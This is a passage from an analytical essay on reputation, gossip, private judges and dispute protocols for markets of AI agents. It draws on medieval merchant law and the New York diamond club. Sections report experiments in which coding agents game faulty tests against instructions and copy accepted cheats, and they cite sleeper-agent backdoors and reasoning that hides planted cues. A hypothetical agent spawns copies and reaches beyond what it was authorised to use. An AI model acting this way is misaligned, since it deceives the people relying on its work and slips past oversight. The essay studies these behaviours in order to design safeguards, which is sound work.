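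The longer horizon in ALIGN (δ = 0.99, compared with 0.8 in CoopEval) probably explains less. DeepSeek's reasoning version and o4-mini still helped at least 80% of the time at δ = 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation under reputation was higher when δ was lower and when players could see fewer past rounds. If a short horizon had been the problem, both changes should have reduced cooperation.

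Judgements in words may have helped because agents already agree on what the words mean. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. o4-mini's cooperation in the donation game fell from 0.98 to 0.20 when the prompts didn't explain the digits, but rose to 0.99 when they defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. With those definitions, four of the eight models reached 0.99 or 1.00.

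The other four did worse with explained digits than with words, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits can't fully replace language. The evidence for this is weak, because with only five seeds, each of the four differences is no larger than about its standard error. Explaining the digits had a much larger effect, so a shared understanding of what a report means seems to matter most. Language models learn in training that "criticism" is bad, but they need to be told what a 0 means.

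CoopEval's records of past moves didn't label defections as offences or justified punishments, so each model had to work out which they were, much as o4-mini had to guess the meaning of an unexplained digit. That could be the main reason the records helped so little. Tewolde and colleagues could test this by adding a one-word verdict to each past move.

### When agents copy the cheat

An agent that learns another agent has cheated can avoid the cheater or imitate it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied imitation in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which wrote code rather than traded. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat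 by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

In most of the experiments, agents could read their teammates' submissions, often labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Exposing the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated anyway.

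A public list of offences may therefore teach other agents how to commit them. A marketplace could reduce this risk by announcing that a seller had faked a security check but not explaining how the seller did it. However, the agents in these experiments had no future trade to lose, and honest code always failed the faulty test. Cheating might spread much less if cheaters lost customers and honest work was rewarded.

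The results also depended on the model. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. All the OpenAI models Vaid tested copied accepted cheats more often than they cheated alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating was more persistent in a different experiment, where agents kept the same conversation open. In that experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted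 cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

Gossip also reduced cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, the number of agents copying an unlabelled cheat fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In the large networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. But warnings had much less effect once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat.

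An official approval can therefore outweigh a witness's objection. If a marketplace's automatic test passes an empty security report, other sellers' agents might conclude that empty reports are acceptable, and a buyer's later complaint might do little to change that conclusion.

### Wrongful exclusion and the way back

Gossip can also lead agents to exclude one that did nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that others could exploit systems like theirs to "unfairly ostracize individuals", and call for ways to verify what agents report.

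Even rare errors matter if one bad report excludes a seller for good. Suppose 1% of honest deliveries lead to a false complaint. After 100 orders, only about 37% of honest sellers (0.99¹⁰⁰) would still be in the market. A more tolerant rule could exclude a seller only after two complaints in ten orders. An honest seller would then have about a 0.4% chance of exclusion over any given ten orders, but a dishonest seller could fake one check in every ten and stay in business.

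Wrongful exclusion also makes the threat of exclusion less effective at deterring cheating. A seller that expects to lose its reputation eventually, however well it behaves, has less reason to protect it. And if a wrongly excluded agent cannot be readmitted, its operator has as much reason as a cheat's operator to start again under a new name.

Existing systems do little to help ostracized agents return. ALIGN keeps every message permanently, and its agents made only four donations each, so they had hardly any time to make amends. In RepuNet, scores can recover after new meetings, but gossip can only cut links, not create them. An isolated agent therefore can't regain a link until another agent meets it directly, however much others praise it. In CoopEval, a defection disappears from view after three rounds, which lets every agent return, including those that haven't changed.

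Under stern judging and similar rules, an offender has to restore its reputation by helping a partner in good standing. This works in the donation game, where a donor can always choose to help, but a seller can't deliver a good security check unless somebody orders one. To get that order, an excluded seller might have to deliver before being paid, so that the buyer risks nothing. The buyer could then keep the check without paying the six cents, and a seller with a bad reputation would have trouble getting anyone to believe its complaint.

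## Private codes and private judges

When a buyer and a seller accuse each other, other traders need a code to define what counts as cheating and a judge to decide whether it happened.

Suppose the seller's agent scans the website's public pages but skips those behind the login. The buyer calls this a fake check, and the seller replies that nobody gets more for six cents. Some traders who hear about it will avoid the seller and others won't, so the seller may lose very little. If a code defines a security check as a scan of every page with a log attached, everyone who accepts the code will recognise the partial scan as an offence. This problem is central to Hadfield and Weingast's account of law, in which ordinary people can punish offenders by withdrawing cooperation, but only if a shared scheme tells them which acts deserve it.

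### A judge who can't make anyone pay

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a model to show why a judge's rulings might work even if the judge has no power to seize anything. The model was inspired by the fairs of Champagne in France, where merchants from distant places traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who sold bad cloth there could be gone before anyone noticed the defect.

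The model starts with a market that has no judge. Two honest traders gain 1 each, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gains α and the partner loses β. If everyone knows what everyone else did in their last deal, strangers can punish a cheat. The cheat has to trade honestly in its next deal while the new partner cheats it, and after that everyone forgives it. Traders have no incentive to cheat if δ(1 + β) is at least α − 1, where δ is the weight they put on the next deal relative to the current one. A cheat will accept its punishment if δ(1 + β) is at least β. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, δ must be at least 0.4 to deter cheating and at least 0.6 to make a cheat accept its punishment, so enforcing the punishment can be harder than deterring the cheating.

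In a large market, telling everybody about every deal would cost too much. Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge, called the law merchant, who keeps just enough information for reputation to work. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, sets out the game in six steps:

1. Before a trade, either party may pay to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid awards against it. Everyone can see who has asked.
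2. The two parties trade, and each can be honest or cheat.
3. A party that asked in step 1 may pay to complain.
4. If an honest party's partner cheated, the judge makes an award against the partner.
5. The loser pays the award or refuses. Nobody can force it to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid award and reports it to those who ask later.

The table applies these rules to the six-cent security check, in which only the seller can cheat. Asking costs 1 cent and complaining costs 2. The award is 8 cents, enough to refund the price and the complaint fee. The seller's δ is 0.8.

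| Step | Cost in cents | Why it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent asks about the seller | 1 | An honest check is worth 4 to the buyer, which leaves 3 |
| Seller's agent runs the check | 2 | Skipping it would lead to an award of 8 |
| Buyer complains about a false report | 2 | The award brings in 8 |
| Seller pays the award | 8 | Later orders are worth 4 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 16 |

Buyers have a reason to pay a cent to ask the judge whether a seller has an unpaid award, even when the system works and the answer is always no. A buyer that hasn't asked can't complain, and the seller knows it, so the seller cheats buyers that try to save the cent. The judge therefore earns money even when there are no disputes. Milgrom and colleagues describe this as bundling, because the fee buys the right to complain, which the buyer wants, and also supports the record that everyone else relies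 on.

The award must be between 2 cents and 4δ/(1 − δ) cents, the value of the seller's later orders. If it were below 2 cents, the seller would gain by cheating and the buyer would lose by complaining. If it were above the upper limit, the seller would refuse to pay. A buyer that expected to collect nothing wouldn't spend 2 cents on a complaint, so the judge would have nothing to record and the award wouldn't deter cheating. At δ = 0.5, the upper limit is 4 cents, so an award of 3 cents works but an award of 8 cents fails.

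Some award will work as long as δ is above one third. A seller with one regular customer needs the same δ to stay honest, so the judge makes up for the lack of repeat business when a seller never meets the same buyer twice. Higher fees reduce this benefit. If complaining cost 5 cents, the award would have to be more than 5 cents, and δ would have to be above 0.56.

Buyers avoid a seller that has refused to pay because, like a known cheat in Greif's model, it has little left to lose. Almendares points out that such a seller can clear its record by paying what it owes. It doesn't need anyone to place an order first, unlike an agent that has to restore its reputation through good work.

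Almendares also compares the law merchant with a blockchain, on which anyone can look up a trader's whole history. He thinks that is more information than a buyer needs, since the buyer only has to know whether the seller has an unpaid award. Limiting the information this way might also suit language models, which cooperated less in CoopEval when they saw a longer chain of records.

### When the judge takes bribes

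A dishonest judge could threaten to invent an unpaid award against an honest seller unless the seller pays a bribe. The seller's later orders are worth 16 cents, so it might pay up to that much to protect them. But the judge could repeat the threat, and a seller that expects this gains little by paying. If sellers refuse, the judge gets nothing for the threat and loses fees by carrying it out. Milgrom and colleagues show that their system can survive some threats of this kind, though they don't claim to cover every form of bribery and extortion.

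A guilty seller might also bribe the judge to dismiss a true complaint, and would pay up to 8 cents to avoid an award of 8 cents. Suppose the judge makes a profit of half a cent whenever a buyer asks about a seller. If only the cheated buyer stops asking, the judge loses about 2 cents of later profit at δ = 0.8, so the bribe is worth taking. But a judge that handles 1,000 orders a round has about 2,000 cents of later profit to lose, so a 0.4% chance that everyone finds out and leaves would be enough to deter the judge.

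A busy judge is therefore safer than one with few cases, if traders can find out about corruption. This is hard because a buyer that accuses the judge is again asking other traders to take its word.

### What happened at the medieval fairs

Milgrom and colleagues wrote that a uniform body of merchant law governed most European trade by the end of the eleventh century, and that judges drawn from commerce administered it. Several historians reject this. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had no private judges, and a dedicated public court sat throughout each fair. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story of a medieval law merchant a myth,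 arguing that medieval commerce left little room for a specialised law and that merchants had little need for one.

Benson (2010), in *It Takes Two Invisible Hands to Make a Market*, defends a looser version, in which merchants across Europe shared basic principles such as freedom of contract while detailed customs varied by place and trade. He cites Genoese contracts with professional carriers, four of which had identically worded clauses by 1248. Merchants at the fairs also bought cloth on credit, since they could sell their spices only after the cloth trading had ended. This is good evidence that merchants had common terms and trusted each other's promises, but it doesn't show who would have punished a broken promise, which is the point in dispute.

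The historians' findings weaken the historical story behind the model more than the model itself. Milgrom and colleagues allowed for judges who were local officials, and suggested that the local lord could appoint them and tax the trade. Their argument requires only that the judge has no power over a merchant who has left, which might be true of a public court too. But if the courts in Champagne could usually make merchants pay, the fairs are not an example of trade without state enforcement.

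### The diamond dealers

The diamond trade in New York is a more recent and better documented case. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club must bring disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, who are also dealers, and can go to court only if the club declines to hear the case. The club keeps the dispute secret if the loser pays. Otherwise, it posts his name and can expel him.

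Richman (2012) explains in *Norms and Law* (*Duke Law Journal*) that expulsion does a dealer little harm in itself. It hurts him because other dealers take it as a sign that he can't be trusted and stop doing business with him. Arbitrators sometimes also turn to a rabbinical court, which can exclude a person from Jewish community life.

Secrecy gives the loser of a dispute a reason to pay, even in a system that depends on reputation. If every dispute became public, a dealer who lost would suffer much of the damage to his reputation whether he paid or not. Under the club's rules, as in the law merchant model, other traders learn only about those who refuse to pay.

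### Do awards bind only because courts enforce them?

Bernstein reports that a dealer who wins can ask a state court to confirm the award, but rarely needs to. Losers may pay because a court would otherwise make them, or because other dealers would otherwise shut them out. As with the Maghribi traders, we can't tell which from the small number of lawsuits.

Richman argues that scholars have confused these two kinds of enforcement. People who settle a dispute "in the shadow of the law" do so privately, taking into account what a court would order. Ordinary commercial arbitration works this way. The parties may choose their own judge and rules, but an American court will enforce the result under the Federal Arbitration Act.

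In "Order without law", the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California. The ranchers ignored the county's property law and followed their own rules about neighbourly behaviour, which they enforced through gossip and scorn. A court would have applied the official law instead of these rules.

Richman groups the diamond club with the ranchers, as a private legal system that enforces its own rulings, although it has judges, procedures and written rules like ordinary arbitration. If dealers had wanted only quick and expert hearings, they could have appointed industry arbitrators and left enforcement to the courts. They chose to maintain costly sanctions of their own, which suggests that the courts weren't reliable enough for this trade. A dealer can easily hide diamonds or carry them abroad, so a court may find nothing to seize.

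Richman adds that the trade in India, which handles about 95% of the world's diamonds, has no arbitrators and no binding arbitration. This supports his view that private sanctions matter more than procedure, but the evidence he quotes is thin. It comes from an interview with one merchant in Mumbai, whose account includes informal judging, because two dealers who can't agree ask a senior, respected person to decide.

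Awards can therefore bind without a court, but only among people who have a lot to lose. Members of a private legal system have good reason to avoid newcomers, who have no reputation at stake and can't prove that they will keep their word. Richman thinks this explains why such systems are rare and why most faded once public courts became reliable. A closed group can also fix prices more easily, and its boycotts may break antitrust law.

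Even a known offender may have little to fear in a mass market. Hoffman argues in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* that reputation worked for diamond merchants because they could detect bad behaviour and pass the news through a few personal contacts. A landlord with 30,000 flats in twelve states has no such ties to its tenants and hardly notices when one leaves. A seller of six-cent checks with thousands of unconnected buyers is in a similar position, unless those buyers consult the same judge.

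### Terms that an agent can find and prove

A judge also needs to know what the parties agreed, which is difficult to establish when two programs make a deal in seconds. David Hoffman, a law professor, and Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that provides arbitration, addressed this in a 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure—and the Courts Are Coming*. According to the AAA's summary of the paper, in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, without such infrastructure courts and regulators will decide disputes between agents with doctrines designed for people, and the results will probably be costly, fragmented and unpredictable.

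A single error repeated across millions of deals could lead to a class action. A company could also be bound by a bargain it never meant to make. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which introduces an interview with McCormack and Hoffman, mentions ratification, a doctrine under which a company can become bound by a deal if it accepts the deal after its agent has made it.

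In June 2026 the AAA and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard for recording the terms of a deal. A seller publishes a file at a standard web address, and the file points to the seller's terms. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms and computes their hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the hash matches the one the seller quoted, the agent pays and the hash is recorded with the payment. Both sides keep a copy of the terms, and either can later prove which version applied.

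The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable", but provides proof of what the agreement was. The summary of the association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, from McCormack's programme on AI and law, adds that LCP doesn't solve model mistakes or settle whether an agent had authority to make the deal.

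A hash also can't make vague terms clear. If the six-cent contract specifies only "a security check", both sides can prove that they agreed to those words and still disagree about the login pages. A diamond arbitrator could fill such a gap from trade customs, but Hoffman warns in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that two agents that close one deal overnight may have no customs or earlier dealings for a judge to consult. Questioning the agents wouldn't help much either, because a language model composes a new explanation each time someone asks. Hoffman cites Anthropic research in which planted cues changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but its written reasoning acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time.

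### Will the market build it?

McCormack and Hoffman argue that the market is unlikely to provide the missing legal infrastructure on its own, so the companies that build agentic commerce should create it deliberately. The AAA's launch statement for LCP gives one reason this could be hard to leave to competition. Neither side would trust a record that belonged to the other side or to a single vendor, and a standard is useful only if most traders share it. Each company would therefore prefer to let others do the work. Private judges face the same problem, because rivals can copy a carefully written precedent without doing the work themselves.

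Benson takes the opposite view, that merchant law emerges whenever a new market does, including online. Two traders try a new contract term, others see that it works and copy it, and no one has to plan the result. The law firm FBT Gibbons offers a second reply in its *Agentic Commerce Series* (2026), suggesting that payment network rules may already govern much of this trade.

LCP supports Benson up to a point. No government ordered it, its licence is free, and its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the stablecoin company Circle. But an arbitration body and a group of large companies designed it together, which is closer to the deliberate effort that McCormack and Hoffman recommend than to gradual copying. The AAA also has a commercial interest, since it sells dispute resolution. Payment networks don't fill the gap for the smallest trades, which agents mostly settle in stablecoins.

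Benson's process should work well for contract terms that help the traders who adopt them. It is less certain to produce rules that mainly protect others, such as a duty to report a judge's mistakes. So the market will probably produce standard terms before it produces judges that strangers have good reason to trust.

### One company's rules for disputes

*ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol; Stone, 2026) proposes a full procedure for resolving disputes between agents. Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, published the proposal in September 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not an internet standard and expires after six months.

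Stone separates disputes that code can settle from those that require judgement. A program can detect a broken signature, a revoked permission or an agent that exceeded clear limits, but it can't decide whether vague instructions covered the work the seller delivered. Stone cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, suggesting that about 40% of the service's cases are about unclear specifications rather than whether something happened. Under ADRP, buyers are therefore asked to attach machine-readable tests to each order, and the case goes to arbitrators if the tests are missing or can't settle it.

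Only an agent's operator, the person or firm behind it, may file a dispute. The agent can send a warning, called a flag, which expires after 72 hours for ordinary disputes unless the operator acts on it. A third party holds the payment in the meantime and releases it to the seller if nobody objects during that period.

This default saves work on honest trades, but it also protects a seller that fakes six-cent checks, because few operators will bother to read a warning about six cents. The fees also discourage disputes. Filing costs 10% of the transaction, with a minimum of $1, and the filer gets the fee back only by winning. A buyer that risks a dollar to recover six cents should file only if its chance of winning is above 94%. The arbitrators are also due at least 50 cents from the loser's money in escrow, which here is only six cents. ADRP's lowest tier, for instant trades, allows no disputes,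 and the security check would probably fall into that tier.

Stone's own example involves a larger sum. An agent told to book a hotel in "Portland" spends $250 on a room in Maine when its operator wanted Oregon. The operator pays a $25 filing fee, the arbitrators split the price 70/30 in the operator's favour, and the operator forfeits half of the fee. The operator ends up with $162.50 and the hotel's side with $75. This result is strange because the hotel supplied the room that the agent booked, and the mistake was made on the operator's side. Under a code concerned only with whether the seller had cheated, the hotel would have kept the full $250.

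Panels of AI arbitrators decide cases worth up to $1,000, and people decide larger ones. SwarmSync chooses the pool of arbitrators, and a random draw picks each panel. If three votes out of five decide a case, a panel drawn from a large pool will have a corrupt majority in fewer than one case in 100 when a tenth of the pool is corrupt, and in about one case in five when a third is. This calculation assumes that arbitrators err independently, but those built on the same AI model may share a bias. Stone therefore recommends a mix of operators, jurisdictions and model providers.

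The draft gives conflicting rules for when arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of default settings gives the buyer a refund, while the text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. The second rule is safer because, with automatic refunds, a dishonest buyer could get its money back by overloading the arbitrators.

Stone also warns operators not to promise that a court will uphold the procedure. AI panels make that outcome less certain. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision, apparently the first of its kind, that set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

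### What would work without a court

Escrow removes the weakest step in the law merchant's procedure, in which the loser decides whether to pay. If a third party already holds the six cents, the judge can return them to the buyer without the seller's consent. This doesn't depend on the seller wanting future orders, so escrow can work even when δ is zero and reputation is useless.

However, it works only if buyers notice bad work and complain. Let d be the share of faked checks that end in a refund. A seller that fakes every check earns an average of 6(1 − d) cents per order, and an honest seller earns 4 cents, so honesty is more profitable only when d is above one third. If silence counts as approval and nobody examines small orders, d will be close to zero. If silence counted as refusal instead, a buyer could keep a good report and get its money back by doing nothing.

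For large numbers of small payments, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance suggests having a trusted intermediary compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment, since a dispute afterwards would cost more than it could recover. This could raise d even if nobody filed a complaint, but the traders would have to trust the intermediary, and it could check only what the terms defined precisely.

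The money in escrow also limits what the buyer can recover. A faked check might let a thief into the firm's website and cost the firm thousands of dollars, while the seller forfeits six cents. A larger deposit from the seller would help, but it would tie up more money, and an honest newcomer might not have enough.

ADRP leaves holding the money to payment companies such as Stripe, which customers can trust partly because a court could punish them for keeping it for themselves. A blockchain program could replace these companies without needing a court, but it would still pay out according to the decision of the judge the parties had named.

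Without courts, LCP's hashes would still prove which terms the parties had accepted, and a private judge could use that proof as easily as a public judge could. Code could still settle disputes about signatures and permissions. But enforcing an ordinary arbitration award would depend on a deposit or on how other traders reacted. Large damages would mostly go unpaid, because a seller would do better by leaving the market than by paying them.

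The law merchant's list of unpaid awards works without a court or a deposit, but only if each seller keeps the same name.

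## What a reputation attaches to

A seller that owes 8 cents under the law merchant's rules can clear its record by paying. It can also open a new wallet under a new name and leave the unpaid award attached to the old one. This is called whitewashing, and the seller gains from it whenever a new name costs less than 8 cents and buyers treat newcomers as well as sellers with clean records.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, conclude that where people can easily change names, traders have to distrust newcomers. Some newcomers are cheats returning under new names, and nobody can tell which, so all of them have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a record. They found such customs on the early internet. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people trading cards for the game Magic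 expected the partner without a reputation to send first.

### What honest newcomers pay

Players in Friedman and Resnick's model meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can freely take new names. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, veterans have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet to make restarting under a new name unattractive. A newcomer's expected earnings in its first round then fall from 1 to just below zero. Veterans gain about half of what newcomers lose, and nobody gets the rest.

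Even so, the market as a whole keeps about 95% of the gains from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. If players instead treated newcomers well and all stopped cooperating after any cheating, a single mistake would end all trade.

The same problem arises with the six-cent security check. Suppose each seller gets one order a round and the discount factor δ is 0.8. An honest seller earns 4 cents per order, so its orders are worth 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20 cents, in total. A seller that cheats gains 2 cents more now but has to buy a new name for F cents in the next round, which counts as 0.8F today. A price of 2.5 cents for a new name is therefore just enough to deter cheating.

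Buyers could instead put newcomers on probation and pay them only 2 cents each for their first few checks, which just covers the cost of the computing. An honest newcomer makes no profit on these checks, while an established seller would make 4 cents on each.

| What a newcomer faces | What an honest newcomer loses (cents) | Largest extra gain from cheating that this deters in an established seller (cents) |
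|---|---|---|
| Entry price of 2.5 cents | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| One check at cost | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Three checks at cost | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Entry price of 20 cents | 20.0 | 16.0 |

Each figure in the last column is 0.8 times the one beside it, because a returning cheat pays the same entry price as an honest newcomer, but one round later. An entry price of 20 cents would take everything an honest newcomer could expect to earn. So if cheating could gain a seller more than an extra 16 cents, any entry price high enough to deter it would also keep honest sellers out.

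A longer probation can fail altogether. If newcomers must do four checks at cost, one that fakes its first check saves 2 cents and starts again under another name. This delays its first full-price order by one round, which costs it only about 1.6 cents. It would do the same in the next round, so buyers would have no reason to try newcomers.

A fee also hurts some people more than others. Suppose a rich player minds losing money a hundredth as much as a poor one. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich player, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in its whole time in the market. Designers of agent markets haven't solved this problem either. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for rating agents that write and check software, lists the treatment of newcomers among its open challenges.

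The amount a seller can steal also grows with its reputation, because a good record attracts larger orders. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that compares its income from staying honest with what it could take today plus the value of starting again. A better record raises both, but they derive conditions under which the gain from theft grows faster, so that the agent becomes more tempted to cheat as its reputation improves. A seller might therefore be reliable for thousands of six-cent checks and then steal the first large payment it receives.

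Gatta and colleagues find that an agent can be more tempted to cheat if it keeps its old name than if it has to take a new one. A single bad rating may do little harm to a seller with thousands of good ones, while a seller with a new name starts with almost no reputation. So even if sellers can't change names, buyers still have to weigh a recent theft much more heavily than a long run of small honest trades.

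### When the name stays and the agent changes

An operator can also keep a good name while changing the agent behind it. Whether the old record is still useful then depends on whether buyers use it to predict how the agent will behave, or to deter the operator from cheating because it could lose its good name.

If a seller earns good ratings with a strong model and then switches to a cheaper one, the old ratings no longer predict much about its work. This can happen without dishonesty, because model providers often update their models without notice. But the threat of losing orders still gives the seller a reason to do good work if the same operator collects the money, just as a restaurant that changes its chef still wants customers to return. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that models already have reputations through benchmarks and word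 of mouth, so buyers could also look up the new model. However, a model's reputation doesn't cover the instructions and tools that a seller has added.

Suppose the operator keeps the model but wipes the agent's memory. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most agent systems already start each interaction afresh and keep no record of past behaviour. The wiped agent doesn't know that it once faked a check, but it has the same model, instructions and tools, so its record is still a fair guide to its behaviour unless the memory contained something it needed for the work. The threat of punishment can also still deter an agent that doesn't remember being punished, because its instructions can tell it that buyers will read its record.

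Copying causes more trouble. Letting exact copies of a trusted agent use its record seems reasonable, since they will probably do the work equally well, but it also lets them all cheat at once while risking only one reputation. A thousand copies under one name could each take six cents in the same minute, collecting $60 before the first complaint appears. If each copy has its own name instead, one can cheat and disappear while the others keep trading for the same operator.

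Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain the difficulty using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does so that Betty can continue. To deter an offence, a punishment has to reach everyone who shares the goal it served, which for copied agents may mean all the copies or only one.

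In the last case, one name covers many agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a home's internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult an outside mapping service and agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the home because its network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the route.

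Reputation can work even when several agents share a name. Customers rate a firm without knowing which employee served them, which gives the firm a reason to find careless employees. An operator can likewise find careless agents if it controls which ones work under its name. However, buyers are rating the average performance of a group of agents that may change before their next order.

### The case against reputation for agents

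In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that these problems can't be fixed, because language-model agents are the wrong kind of thing to have a reputation. They begin with eight conditions they consider necessary for reputation to work. In their view, people meet these conditions because each has one body, which persists, suffers and can't easily be duplicated.

Hu and colleagues then describe four features of agents that undermine the conditions. An agent consists of replaceable parts, such as its model, instructions, tools and memory. Its persona, the character it displays, is easy to change. In one experiment they cite, assigning a different persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Its memory is detachable, and its model doesn't learn from what happens after training. Finally, anyone who controls an agent can copy, delete or replace it at almost no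 cost.

The table shows which features they hold responsible for the failure of each condition.

| Condition for reputation | What it means | Features of agents that undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Past ratings apply to whoever trades now | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
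| Iteration | The same parties deal repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Observability | Others can see or reliably learn what happened | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The party and the community both remember | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing a reputation is costly to the party | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from the punishment | Detachable memory, easy copying |

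Hu and colleagues infer from these failures that you can't tell what is acting from an agent's name or predict what it will do from its record, and that punishment doesn't reform it. They compare an agent's rating to a credit score for a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate identities may not share memories. Courts have never agreed on who is responsible when one of those identities commits an offence, even though the identities share a body, which agents don't.

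They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and also harmful, because a high score means little but leads people to entrust more to an agent. They propose instead to constrain agents in advance, monitor them in real time and stop them automatically when they depart from what their operators have declared.

### Does a sanction have to hurt?

Hu and colleagues support the condition about sanctions with research showing that social exclusion activates a brain region also involved in physical pain. This may explain why exclusion works on people, but it doesn't follow that exclusion works only on beings it hurts. In Greif's model, an overseas agent stays honest because his future wages are worth more than the goods he could steal, and the model doesn't include pain. Arbel and colleagues add that even bacteria change direction to avoid toxins. If a penalty makes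 one route to a goal less favorable, an agent that pursues the goal competently will tend to choose another route.

The sanction can also work entirely through the operator, who loses income and changes the agent's configuration. Hu and colleagues answer the objection that corporations have reputations but no bodies by saying that shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. This answer weakens their case considerably, because an agent with an operator also has someone behind it who can lose money.

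They reply that holding the operator responsible works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable, but works less well when agents delegate to one another through a long chain and the person blamed had little control over what happened. It fails when the agent has no operator. The argument then depends on how many agents have an operator whom others can identify and who has something to lose, rather than on what language models are. Hu and colleagues say that the trend is towards agents without such an operator and give examples, but they don't measure it. Hodge's finding that most participants in x402 payments don't declare who owns their addresses suggests that the problem is already common, at least for buyers who want to know whom they are dealing with.

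### The other conditions

Several of the remaining conditions are less strict than Hu and colleagues suggest. Agents cooperated in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments even though no pair met twice, so the same two parties don't have to meet repeatedly. Hu and colleagues also cite Friedman and Resnick for a proof that "cooperation collapses" when names are free, but the proof shows that most cooperation can survive, although newcomers are worse off.

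Agents can also learn from what happens to others. In Vaid's experiments, fewer agents copied a teammate's cheat when the record showed that an audit had penalised it. They learned this from text they read during the task, which required no lasting change to their models.

Hu and colleagues illustrate agents' lack of memory with a "virtual jail". An agent told in its prompt that it has been punished may express regret and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when the prompt is reset. But an operator can put the lesson back at the start of every task, and can also repair the configuration directly. This reforms the agent more reliably than relying on its regret, although buyers may have no way to check the repair.

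If a model and the rest of its configuration stay the same between tasks, its past work should predict its future work better than a person's past work predicts theirs. In response to hopes for agents that learn continually, Hu and colleagues note that such learning would make behaviour less stable. By the same reasoning, fixed models help with behavioural continuity, one of the conditions they say agents fail to meet.

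Hu and colleagues still have a strong case on continuity, because buyers can't see whether an agent's configuration has stayed the same. Even an unchanged agent can behave well in one setting and badly in another. They cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a particular cue appears, in which the behaviour persisted after safety training. A dishonest operator could build an agent that does every low-priced check properly and steals only from large customers. But Hu and colleagues go too far in calling an agent's score systematically misleading in general, because a seller that has no such plan and runs the same software every day leaves a useful record.

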